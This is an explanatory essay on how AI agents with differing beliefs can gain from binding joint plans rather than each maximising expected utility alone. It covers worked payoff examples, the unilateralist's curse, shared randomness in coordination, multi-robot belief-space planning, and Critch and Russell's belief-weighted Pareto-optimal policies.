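# Joint commitment versus individual expected-utility maximisation among AI agents with different beliefs

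## Beliefs, payoffs and joint plans: the terms and a worked case

In a joint commitment, several agents bind themselves in advance to a single plan that specifies what each will do and receive, however events turn out. In the usual alternative in economics and decision theory, each agent is free to choose, at every decision, whatever it expects will best serve its own goals. An agent here is anything that deliberates and acts, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system that negotiates on a firm's behalf. The two approaches can lead to different results whenever one agent's payoff depends on what another does. Comparing them is more complicated when agents disagree about how the world works, because they assign different probabilities to the outcomes of the same plan.

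A small example with invented numbers introduces most of the terms. A and B are AI agents acting for two different firms. Together they can run a project that pays each firm 4 if demand for the product is high and 0 if it is low. If either agent declines, each firm takes a safe job that pays 3. A thinks high demand is 90% likely, and B thinks it is 60% likely.

### Expected utility

The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. In symbols, if agent *i* gives probability *pᵢ(s)* to each state of the world *s*, and *uᵢ(x, s)* is the value to it of doing *x* in that state, then

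EUᵢ(x) = Σₛ pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(x, s).

The project is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 to A and 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 to B. The safe job pays each firm 3, so A prefers the project and B prefers the safe job. If each firm decides alone, B declines the project and both firms get 3.

The values must measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just rank them, because they are multiplied by probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard way to set them, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam is exactly as good to the traveller as Bangkok for certain, then Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The safe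 job's value is likewise three quarters of the way from that of the project's failure to that of its success, so an agent should join if it thinks high demand is more than 75% likely, as A does and B does not.

This procedure measures one agent's preferences at a time, so it does not show that a payoff of 4 benefits A's firm as much as B's. In the example, the payoffs are sums of money and each agent values each extra unit as much as the last, so a payment can transfer value between the firms without anyone having to compare their welfare.

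### Information, priors and payoffs

B might have refused for any of three reasons, which call for different remedies. B might have seen a discouraging sales report that A has not. B might have read just what A has read and still expect less, because it started from different assumptions or uses a different model of the market. Or B might agree with A about demand but stand to gain less. If success paid B's firm only 3, the project would be worth 2.7 to it even at a 90% chance of success.

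One source of different beliefs is different information. An agent's prior is its set of probabilities before it sees a piece of evidence, and its posterior is its set afterwards. Agents with identical priors can end up with different posteriors, as Pacuit and Roy (2010) show with a card game in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*. Before the deal, both players think that any given card in the other's hand has a 2 in 54 chance of being a joker. One player then picks up both jokers and knows the other has none, while the opponent, holding no joker, now puts the chance at 2 in 49. Neither has reasoned badly, and their probabilities would agree if they showed each other their cards. In *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025) model players who bet on a possibly biased coin and all estimate the bias by the same method. One player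 has seen more past tosses than the others, and they work out when that player gains by selling some of the record to a rival.

Much of economics assumes that every difference in belief is like the one in the card game, so that agents would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Pacuit and Roy call this common prior assumption "not an innocuous" one, though they also report the main methodological argument for it, that a theorist who may invent a new prior for each agent can explain almost anything. Morris, in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), asks why economists have been so much more willing to accept personal utilities than personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both from an individual's choices.

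If priors differ, sharing evidence may not bring beliefs closer together. Suppose A and B both read a market survey and agree that its gloomy result was four times as likely if demand is low as if demand is high. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each divides its odds on high demand by four. A's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, or about 69%. B's fall from 3 to 2 to 3 to 8, or about 27%. The gap between them has grown from 30 to about 42 percentage points. A long enough run of surveys would bring them together, but the firms have to decide before then.

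Talking does not reliably help either. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) describes a 1982 result by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis that if agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, and each updates on what the others announce, they eventually agree. With different priors, they may never agree. In one of the paper's examples, one agent announces that an asset is worth 1/3 and another announces −1/3. Neither learns anything from the other's number, so their estimates stay the same. Beliefs that still differ after agents have shared their evidence are called heterogeneous beliefs. A and B have such beliefs in the rest of the example. They have pooled their reports and each knows the other's probability, but neither sees a reason to change its own.

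*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) offers some evidence on whether AI agents really differ like this. Language models from seven providers scored company calls on thirteen measures. The spread between the models was not significantly related to the dispersion or errors of analysts' forecasts, bid-ask spreads, trading volume or return variance. If the models disagreed because a call was ambiguous, one would expect investors and analysts to disagree more after it too, so the result fits the view that much of the disagreement comes from the models and not from the text. But it is a null result, and random noise in the scores would produce it just as well.

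A cleaner test would vary information and model separately. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) does roughly this. It used groups of three, either copies of one model or one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each model an information package from which to forecast. Each model then saw all three forecasts with the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. If a gap remains after the exchange in a mixed group but does not appear among copies, it may well come from a difference in models.

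### A plan that both prefer

Suppose A offers to pay B 2 if the project goes ahead and demand is low, and assume for now that A is certain to pay. A then expects 3.6 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4, and B expects 2.4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. Both figures are above 3, so both agents want the project.

| Arrangement | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 3 | 3 |
| Project, no promise | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Project, A certain to pay 2 if demand is low | 3.4 | 3.2 |

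Both A and B gain from any payment *t* between 1.5 and 6, not only from a payment of 2. A gains when 3.6 − 0.1*t* exceeds 3, which requires *t* < 6, and B gains when 2.4 + 0.4*t* exceeds 3, which requires *t* > 1.5.

The offer works because the two agents disagree about how likely low demand is. A thinks it will probably never have to hand anything over, so promising 2 lowers its expected payoff by only 0.2. B thinks low demand is quite likely, so the same promise raises its expected payoff by 0.8. Critch and Russell (2017) describe the same effect in *Servant of Many Masters*, where two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 can bet $100 on it and both expect to profit.

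Two variations show how the gain depends on the disagreement. If A pays B a flat sum regardless of demand, B needs at least 0.6 to join and A can spare at most 0.6, so at best both end up exactly as well off as with the safe job. The gain therefore comes entirely from making the payment depend on demand, which they disagree about. If they instead agree on a probability *p*, the project is worth 4*p* to each of them. Above 75%, both join without any promise. Below 75%, the two together expect less than the 6 they would get from the safe jobs, and a payment from one to the other cannot raise the total.

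A's offer, with the project attached, is a joint plan: a rule, fixed in advance, for what each agent does and receives in every contingency. The idea has a long history in economics. Roger Myerson's Nobel Prize lecture (2007) describes a coordination mechanism as a plan for how a society's decisions should depend on the information people report. Critch and Russell give the version that matters most when beliefs differ. They consider one machine that serves several owners, and a policy that tells it what to do after each possible history of observations and actions. The owners know the policy and one another's beliefs, and have stopped changing their minds in response to each other. A policy π is then Pareto-optimal if, for any other policy π′ and any owner *j*,

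Eʲ[Uʲ; π′] > Eʲ[Uʲ; π] implies Eˡ[Uˡ; π′] < Eˡ[Uˡ; π] for some owner *l*.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one owner better off without making another worse off. The superscript on each E means that each owner judges this by its own probabilities, not by an agreed or correct set. The same definition applies to a plan for several agents. The safe job is not Pareto-optimal, because A and B both prefer the project with the promise. That plan may not be Pareto-optimal either, since a larger bet, in which B also pays A something when demand is high, could leave both expecting more.

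How good a plan looks also depends on when one evaluates it. Economists distinguish three stages: ex ante, before the evidence arrives; interim, when agents have evidence but the outcome is still open; and ex post, when the outcome is known. A and B both like the plan ex ante. Ex post, if demand is low, A is down 2 and B is up 2, and both would have been better off with the safe job. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which welfare is evaluated and in whether they allow for agents' incentives. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, works out how efficiency at each stage relates to agents' differing priors.

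### Why the promise fails in a single round

All of this assumed that A pays. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes on this point between cooperative game theory, in which players can make binding agreements before they play, and non-cooperative game theory, in which they cannot. The main tool of the latter is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

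If the firms will deal with each other only once, and nobody can make A pay, the promise fails. When demand is low, the project earns nothing, and A can either pay B and finish at −2 or keep its money and finish at 0. An agent that maximises its own expected utility at that point keeps the money, whatever it intended when it made the promise. B can see this in advance, so it gives the promise no value, expects 2.4 from the project, and declines. Both firms then get 3. "Join, and pay if demand is low" is not a Nash equilibrium, because if B joins, A expects 3.6 from breaking the promise and 3.4 from keeping it.

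David Hume described the same trap in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Both would gain if they helped each other harvest, but the one who gets help first will have no reason to return it. The other therefore never offers, and they lose their crops "for want of mutual confidence and security".

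B's problem differs from the stag hunt, a better-known problem that uses the same three numbers. In the encyclopedia's version, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3, and one who waits for the stag alone gets 0. The danger is that the partner will not turn up, so hunters who trust each other to turn up have no difficulty. B, however, may refuse even if it is quite sure that A will do its share of the work, because the work might earn nothing and A would then keep its money.

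B needs only to know A's payoffs and expect A to act on them, and does not have to think A is dishonest. If A valued keeping its word at more than 2, A would pay and B could rely on that, but the payoffs would then differ from those given. Repeated dealings, or a device such as escrow that secures the payment, would also change the calculation.

### What the comparison is between

The collapse also hurts A, which is free to break its promise but would be better off without that freedom. By its own estimate, A gets 3 instead of 3.4, so it would give up as much as 0.4 of its payoff for a way to bind itself. Binding itself would be the choice that maximises A's expected utility, so an agent can commit itself without giving up expected-utility maximisation.

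Philosophers illustrate the single-agent version with Homer's Ulysses, who wants to sail past the Sirens and go home but foresees that he will want to stay once he hears them. *Decision Theory* calls a chooser naive if it picks the best path through the whole sequence of choices and assumes that it will follow it, and sophisticated if it works out what it will actually want at each later point and plans around that. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the everyday case of a worker who signs up for automatic pension deductions with a penalty for withdrawal, because they would otherwise give in to a small indulgence each month.

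Ulysses and the saver need protection from a change in their own preferences, whereas A values money exactly as much after the bad news as before. By then B has already joined, so A has nothing left to gain from keeping its promise and would only bear the cost. A needs to bind itself in advance because B can predict what A would do otherwise.

An agent can maximise expected utility in two ways. It can optimise once, over whole plans, using its ex ante beliefs, and then carry out the chosen plan even if a step has become unattractive. Or it can optimise again at each step, using its current beliefs and options, knowing that it and every other agent will do the same later. An agent that optimises step by step will still bind itself to a plan if it has a worthwhile way to do so. The two methods lead to different choices when the agent has no way to bind itself, or when doing so would lose more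 expected utility than the plan would gain. Having several agents complicates this, because each ranks the plans by its own probabilities. In the example, A and B can agree on a plan only because their probabilities conflict.

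## When acting on one's own estimate does worse, and when it does not

A and B worked for different firms, and each cared only about its own payoff. Suppose instead that several agents share one goal, so they all assign the same value to any given outcome and differ only in their estimates of what an action will do. Each agent's own judgment is often still not good enough, even though none of them has a reason to cheat.

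### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everybody. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

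In the model, an action has a true value *V*, the same for everyone, which nobody knows. Each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error of its own and acts if the result is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If *V* is negative, a given agent wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of them does so with probability

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose five agents each estimate the value of an action whose true value is −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each agent mistakenly acts only if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so at least one acts 58% of the time. Adding four well-meaning agents who are no worse at judging than the first therefore more than triples the risk that someone acts.

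The problem arises because the agent with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even though no agent in this model is selfish or biased. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction has often overvalued the prize.

If the five hold a majority vote, at least three of them have to make the same mistake before the group does, which happens only 3% of the time. Requiring unanimity would prevent nearly every bad action, but it would also block many good ones. When the action is worth +1, each agent wrongly opposes it 16% of the time, so at least one of the five blocks it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council as an example, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interest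 rather than a different view of the common good.

| Who decides | Takes an action worth −1 | Misses an action worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |
| One agent, chosen in advance | 16% | 16% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |

A majority vote is a joint plan, and it works only if each outvoted agent refrains from an action it still judges worth taking. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". They also imagine five nations voting on whether to cool the planet, one of which intends to go ahead whatever the result, and they doubt that the other four should give it a vote.

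An obvious objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues, for example, would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful corrective. This is a fair reply, but it makes the practical advice depend on how reluctant a group's members already are to act alone, which the model cannot determine.

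### Can better reasoning replace the vote?

An agent could also correct its own estimate. Its choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others must have thought poorly of the idea, which is evidence against it. So the agent should ask whether the action would still look good if everyone else had decided against it. Sensible bidders make a similar correction when they bid less than they think the prize is worth.

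Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier draft, work out how cautious such an agent should be. They suppose that true values also follow a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that agents act only if their estimates exceed a threshold *T*. With symmetric errors, the best threshold is the one that maximises

∫ V · P(V) · [1 − F(T − V)ᴺ] dV,

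where P(V) is the prior probability density of each value and the bracket is the chance that at least one agent's estimate exceeds *T*. The answer is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four agents take an action worth −1 about 9% of the time, down from 50%, and miss an action worth +1 about 6% of the time. They need no vote and no promises.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online post, applies a well-known analysis of jury voting to a simpler case. An action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of *n* agents gets a private sign that is right with probability *p*. Suppose that everyone simply follows its sign. An agent with a favourable sign, asking what follows if its choice is decisive, should put the probability that the action is good at

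1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻²).

For five agents who are each right 75% of the time, this is 1 in 28, so the agent should hold back. But the others can reason in the same way. If they would all hold back whatever they saw, the agent learns nothing from their silence and should go back to trusting its own sign. The reasoning is consistent only if each agent acts on a favourable sign some of the time, which for these five means about 43% of the time. If the action is bad, someone then takes it 43% of the time, which matches the previous figure by coincidence, compared with 76% if all of them follow their signs. If the action is good, the group misses it 14% of the time. Majority vote is wrong only 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. In much larger groups, agents who reason this way still take about 42% of bad actions, while the error rate of majority vote falls towards zero.

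So individual reasoning helps, though less than voting, and it requires the agents to know a great deal about one another. In the threshold calculation, every agent knows how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that the others use the same rule.

Agents with different priors may not share such a model. Suppose each of the five is right 75% of the time, and believes this of itself, but thinks the others are right only 55% of the time. An agent that sees a favourable sign starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the action is good. Four contrary opinions multiply those odds by (45/55)⁴, or about 0.45. That leaves a 57% probability that the action is good, so the agent acts. Any other agent with a favourable sign does the same. A bad action therefore goes ahead 76% of the time, just as often as if nobody had made any correction, even though each agent has asked the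 right question and answered it correctly by its own beliefs.

The post argues that identical priors are sufficient for the correction but not necessary. That seems right, since a small difference in priors would change the answer only a little. The agents do need to share a view of how far to trust each other's judgment. A vote can work even without that shared view. Each of the five overconfident agents expects to be wrong 25% of the time if it decides alone, 33% of the time under a majority vote, and 47% of the time in a free-for-all. Each would therefore most like to decide alone, but if no agent can get the others to hand over the decision, all five prefer, on their own mistaken figures, to bind themselves to the vote.

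### Near-ties and shared randomness

The errors so far have been large, but Jessica Taylor's *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018) shows that tiny ones can also break coordination. Two players simultaneously choose X or Y. Each gets 1 if both choose X, *u* if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. They can talk beforehand, but each sees *u* only after they have talked, and with its own small error.

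The natural agreement is to choose X if *u* looks smaller than 1 and Y otherwise. When *u* is exactly 1, each player is as likely to see a number just above 1 as just below it, so half the time they choose differently and get nothing. Choosing the same option matters much more here than which option they choose.

A cleverer rule will not solve this. Taylor proves that if the players choose independently, then for any pair of rules there is some *u* from 0 to 2 at which their expected payoff is at least 0.5 below the best available. Because of the noise, the probability that player 1 chooses Y changes smoothly as *u* rises. If that probability is at least 50% when *u* is 0, the pair can expect at most 0.5 instead of 1. If it is at most 50% when *u* is 2, they can expect at most 1.5 instead of 2. Otherwise it equals 50% at some *u* in between, where the players match only half the time, whatever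 player 2 does.

Shared randomness fixes this. Suppose each observation is within 0.01 of the truth, and both players see the same random number, which sets a common cut-off between 0.9 and 1.1. Their observations differ by at most 0.02, so the cut-off falls between the two at most 10% of the time. The players sometimes both choose the slightly worse option, but they lose little when they do. With less noise, they can use a narrower range and lose almost nothing.

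Several commenters on the post asked why the players could not agree on a fixed cut-off. A fixed cut-off of 1.05 moves the problem to cases where *u* is about 1.05. If the players have a prior over *u*, they can put the cut-off where *u* is unlikely to fall, and Taylor accepts that they then need no random number. But players with different priors might not agree on where that is. A random draw gives them the same guarantee without requiring them to agree on this, provided they have agreed in advance how to use the draw.

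Agents trained by imitation have a related problem. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) concerns agents that learn to find paths around one another by copying an expert planner. Even if each agent learns exactly how often the expert picks each move, the group can still produce combinations that the expert would not, because the agents draw their moves independently. Suppose an expert sends one of two robots through a doorway first, choosing each half the time. If the robots copy those frequencies independently, half the time they will both go or both wait.

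### Robots that plan from different evidence

Robots on a team often have different beliefs because they have seen different places. Each robot commonly works out the best plan for the whole team and then carries out its own part. Kundu, Shimron and colleagues (2024) show how this can fail in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*. Each of two robots concludes that it should make move 2 while the other makes move 1, so both make move 2, a combination that neither thought best.

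In their method, a robot first finds the best joint action given its own evidence. It then works out what its partner would choose after each reading the partner might have taken, and what the partner would expect the robot to choose after each reading the robot might have taken. If the answer is always the same joint action, the robot acts without sending anything. Otherwise, one of the robots sends a reading and they check again.

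They tested this in a simulation where two robots searched for disaster victims for 200 steps, using sensors that were wrong a quarter of the time. Robots that never communicated chose different joint actions in 86% to 90% of steps. Robots that shared everything never did, but they sent 400 messages. The new method also had no mismatches and averaged 238 to 250 messages, but it took at least ten times the computing time. *When to Communicate* (2026) attributes the value of communication to differences in agents' beliefs. The reduction in messages here suggests a refinement, that a reading is worth sending only if it might change what an agent does.

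The results were weaker on data from real robots mapping the inside of a building. Robots that did not communicate mismatched in 38% of planning sessions. A relaxed version of the method, which accepts some risk of a mismatch, still led to mismatches in 24% to 31% of sessions and used 57% to 65% as many communication rounds as full sharing.

Robots that agree on what to do may still choose badly. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) describes two fire-spotting robots, each of which has seen that its own square is clear. Each is unsure about the other's square, so both favour swapping places. But their combined evidence shows that a third square is the most uncertain, so both should look there. The paper's method has each robot estimate which joint action would be best if it knew everything both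 have seen.

In a simulation on a 4 × 4 grid, the earlier method cut mismatches from 50% to 25%. Judged on all the evidence, however, it scored −7.55, while robots that never communicated scored −7.57. The newer method scored −7.45 with the same number of mismatches, and full sharing scored −7.44. These gaps are much smaller than the spread in each score, which was 0.4 to 0.5, so the ranking is only suggestive.

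Both methods assume that the two robots started with the same prior and know how each other's sensors work, so each can list the beliefs the other might hold. If their priors differed, they could share every sensor reading and still disagree about the best joint action. They would then need a rule for whose model to use, and might have to bargain over it even though they have the same goal.

### When acting alone is good enough, or better

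Agents gain little from a joint plan when payoffs are separable, meaning that the total is a sum of parts that each depend on only one agent's action, as when two robots clean different buildings. If the robots have the same beliefs, they maximise the total by each maximising its own part. If their beliefs differ, a joint plan might still help in one way, by letting them trade influence over decisions. Each robot would defer to the other on a choice in its own building that it considers trivial, in return for a say over a choice in the other building that it considers important.

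Acting alone is also safer when mistakes are easy to undo. In the five-agent example, suppose the action is as likely to be worth +1 as −1, and reversing a bad action reduces the loss from 1 to a smaller amount. Letting any agent act alone does better than a majority vote if the remaining loss is below about 0.06, because the majority rejects 3% of good actions. If voting is slow or uses many resources, acting alone does better even when the remaining loss is larger. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a bad effect may go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse, and that agents who disagree may waste effort undoing one another's work.

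For some problems, it helps if agents try different methods. If exactly one of two methods will work and two agents each favour a different one, one of them is certain to succeed if both follow their own beliefs. A vote that put both on the same method would remove that certainty. But a joint plan can assign them different methods, and if both agents favoured the same method, only such a plan would get one of them to try the other.

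Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, simulated four agents searching a 50 × 50 grid for a target. When at least two had to reach it, agents that never communicated succeeded 40% of the time. Agents that constantly broadcast their best guesses did slightly worse, at 39%. The success rate rose to 64% when agents constantly shared fuller beliefs, and to 73% when they shared those beliefs only after they had changed substantially. In 96% to 99% of the failed runs with constant messages, the agents had converged on nearly the same wrong beliefs. They counted old evidence as new each time a message repeated it.

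The simulation shows that agents can agree closely and all be wrong, but it does not support avoiding communication altogether. When all four agents had to reach the target, those that sent occasional messages succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 1.6% for those that never communicated. The simulation also did not include a plan that gave each agent a quarter of the grid, which would have kept their searches apart.

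Voting offers less protection when the voters tend to make the same mistakes. The 3% error rate applies when the five agents' errors are independent. If half the variance in those errors is shared, a majority takes the action worth −1 about 11% of the time, and at least one agent acting alone does so 41% of the time. If the errors are identical, as they might be for copies of one model reading the same evidence, both figures are 16%, so the curse disappears and voting has no benefit.

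A joint plan can be riskier than separate choices, even when errors are independent, if the group needs only one member to get things right. Suppose five agents each choose how to protect their own copy of some vital data, and each chooses badly 16% of the time. They lose every copy in about 1 case in 10,000 if they choose separately, but in about 3 cases in 100 if they all follow a majority vote.

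## What an efficient joint plan looks like when beliefs differ

Agents that share a goal can settle their differences by voting on what will achieve it. A and B, which negotiate for two different firms, have different goals, so their joint plan must also settle how much each firm's payoff counts. Economists' standard method for deciding this works when the agents hold the same beliefs but fails when their beliefs differ. Under the rule that replaces it, the agent that predicts events better gains influence over the plan's goals.

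### Fixed weights when beliefs agree

The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose 1955 theorem *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises. Suppose that every individual maximises expected utility, as does a planner who decides for them all, and that the planner never overrides a preference they all share. The planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. For two people, the sum is

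w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where the weights are fixed, cannot be negative, and add up to 1. The theorem leaves the weights themselves open, so the people involved still have to bargain over them.

Critch and Russell derive a version of Harsanyi's theorem for a machine that serves several owners over time. If the owners have the same prior, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there is a weighted sum of their utilities whose expected value the machine always maximises, given what it has observed. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that many ways of combining preferences that he had once thought were alternatives to a weighted sum turned out to be weighted sums. He added that Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone has the same beliefs, though it is usually stated without making this explicit.

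### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell use an example to show what goes wrong without that assumption. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other believes but doesn't change their own belief.

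If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own probabilities. Both prefer this plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

As with A and B, the gain depends on disagreement, but here mild disagreement is not enough. Gambling on a whole cake beats a certain half only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, each would expect 18 from the bet, less than from splitting the cake.

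Now suppose that the robot looks at the cake and then maximises a sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights, it splits the cake, because splitting scores ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20, while giving everything to one person scores ½ × 30 = 15. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, it gives Bob everything, and if her weight is above 2/3, it gives her everything. The cake's colour never changes the robot's choice, because it does not affect anyone's utility.

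The one possible loophole is a tie. When Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could let the colour decide. But Alice would still never get more than half, and would expect at most 20. The same goes for Bob when Alice's weight is 2/3. So under any policy based on fixed weights, at least one of them expects less than the 27 they would expect from the bet.

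Giving the robot a compromise between their beliefs would not help, because it already knows the colour when it cuts the cake. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a more general result about planners with their own utility function and beliefs. The individuals have diverse tastes, and each may consider a range of probabilities plausible. A planner that respects every preference they share can give all of them positive weight only if their predictions partly agree. In some cases, even slight disagreement in their predictions forces the planner to follow a single individual.

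### Why the weights have to move

Critch and Russell avoid this result by letting the machine's priorities depend on what it observes. They start by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected payoff under her probabilities on the horizontal axis and Bob's under his on the vertical axis. The bet is at (27, 27) and the even split is at (20, 20). The robot can also toss a fair coin at the start to choose between two policies and follow the chosen one throughout, which gives the point halfway between them. Biased coins give the other points on the line segment between the two policies. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no holes or dents.

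At any point on the outer edge of a convex set, one can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line corresponds to a pair of weights. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some w₁ and w₂. This looks like Harsanyi's sum, but E₁ uses Alice's probabilities and E₂ uses Bob's. The converse also holds if both weights are positive. If one weight is zero, a policy can maximise the sum and still waste something that the ignored owner wanted.

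Suppose a hidden coin, which lands on Alice's side with probability w₁, has decided both whose model of the world is true and whose utility counts. The sum above is then the expected utility of a single agent that knows the weights but not how the coin landed. A policy that is efficient for the two owners is therefore also the best policy for this agent.

As that agent observes the world, it learns about the coin by Bayes' rule. After a series of observations *o*, its odds on Alice's side are w₁P₁(o) to w₂P₂(o), where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to those observations. The machine should therefore always choose the action that maximises

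w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o].

The machine estimates what an action will do for each owner using that owner's beliefs. It then weights each owner by their starting weight multiplied by the probability they assigned to what has happened. These probabilities are conditional on the machine's past actions, so no owner gains weight by predicting what the machine will do. If the owners have the same beliefs, the probabilities P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal, so the relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

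In the cake example, equal starting weights become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob if the cake is red. Alice then has 90% of the total, well above the two-thirds at which the robot gives her everything. More generally, a red cake multiplies her odds by nine. She needs odds of at least 2 to 1, so she must start with at least 2 to 9, a weight of 2/11. By the same reasoning, Bob gets a whole green cake if Alice's starting weight is at most 9/11. The bet is therefore optimal for any starting weight between those two. Extending the calculation gives every efficient plan that does not involve tossing a coin:

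| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Always splitting the cake is not in the table, because no starting weights make it efficient.

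A and B can use the same rule to improve on their own plan, the project with A's promise, from which A expected 3.4 and B 3.2. A thinks high demand is 90% likely and B thinks it is 60% likely, so A's weight relative to B's rises by a factor of 1.5 if demand is high and falls by a factor of 4 if it is low. An efficient plan should therefore tend to favour A when demand is high and B when it is low.

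Suppose they keep their safe jobs, which pay 3 each, and bet on demand, with B paying A 0.8 if it is high and A paying B 2 if it is low. A expects 3 + 0.72 − 0.2 = 3.52, and B expects 3 − 0.48 + 0.8 = 3.32. If they can observe demand without running the project, both expect more from the bet than from the project. Because each values every unit of money equally, doubling the stakes would double both expected gains, and they would want to keep raising the stakes until one of them could not pay. But the bet produces nothing, and economists and philosophers dispute whether such gains are real.

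Critch (2017) also speculates about the hidden coin in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the argument. The coin links facts to values, since evidence that Alice's model is right is also evidence that her goals are the ones to pursue. Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked roughly like such a machine, the shift in weights might feel to that person like discovering the answer to a moral question, although philosophers usually consider it a confusion to link facts to values this way.

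### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem applies only to owners who know one another's beliefs and have stopped revising their own in response. Critch told Filan that people rarely reach this point. For example, two people might disagree about whether a loss of privacy would cause distress, and find much later that they had meant different things by "distress". In Critch's experience, talking for longer always reveals some such confusion or a difference in information.

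The rule rewards good predictions whatever their source, so Alice would be unwise to bet against Bob if he has seen evidence that she has not. Critch suggests she might instead give up some of her weight in return for his evidence, but leaves open how to arrange this trade.

The machine must also remember everything it has observed and done, and the owners must be unable to change its policy later. The second condition is demanding because, once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob has nothing to gain from letting it follow the plan. Critch and Russell accept that the approach helps only if owners still uphold the contract after they have lost such a bet.

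Even when all this holds, the theorem only narrows the choice of plan. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never agree to it. Each owner has a fallback, which is what it gets without a deal, and a workable plan has to beat both fallbacks. If Alice could get half a cake elsewhere, she would reject the first two plans in the table. The weights can also leave a tie. When Alice's starting weight is exactly 2/11, the plans on either side of that boundary and any coin toss between them score equally well. Alice, however, expects 18 from one plan and 27 from the other. The owners would then have to choose among the tied plans as well as agree on the weights.

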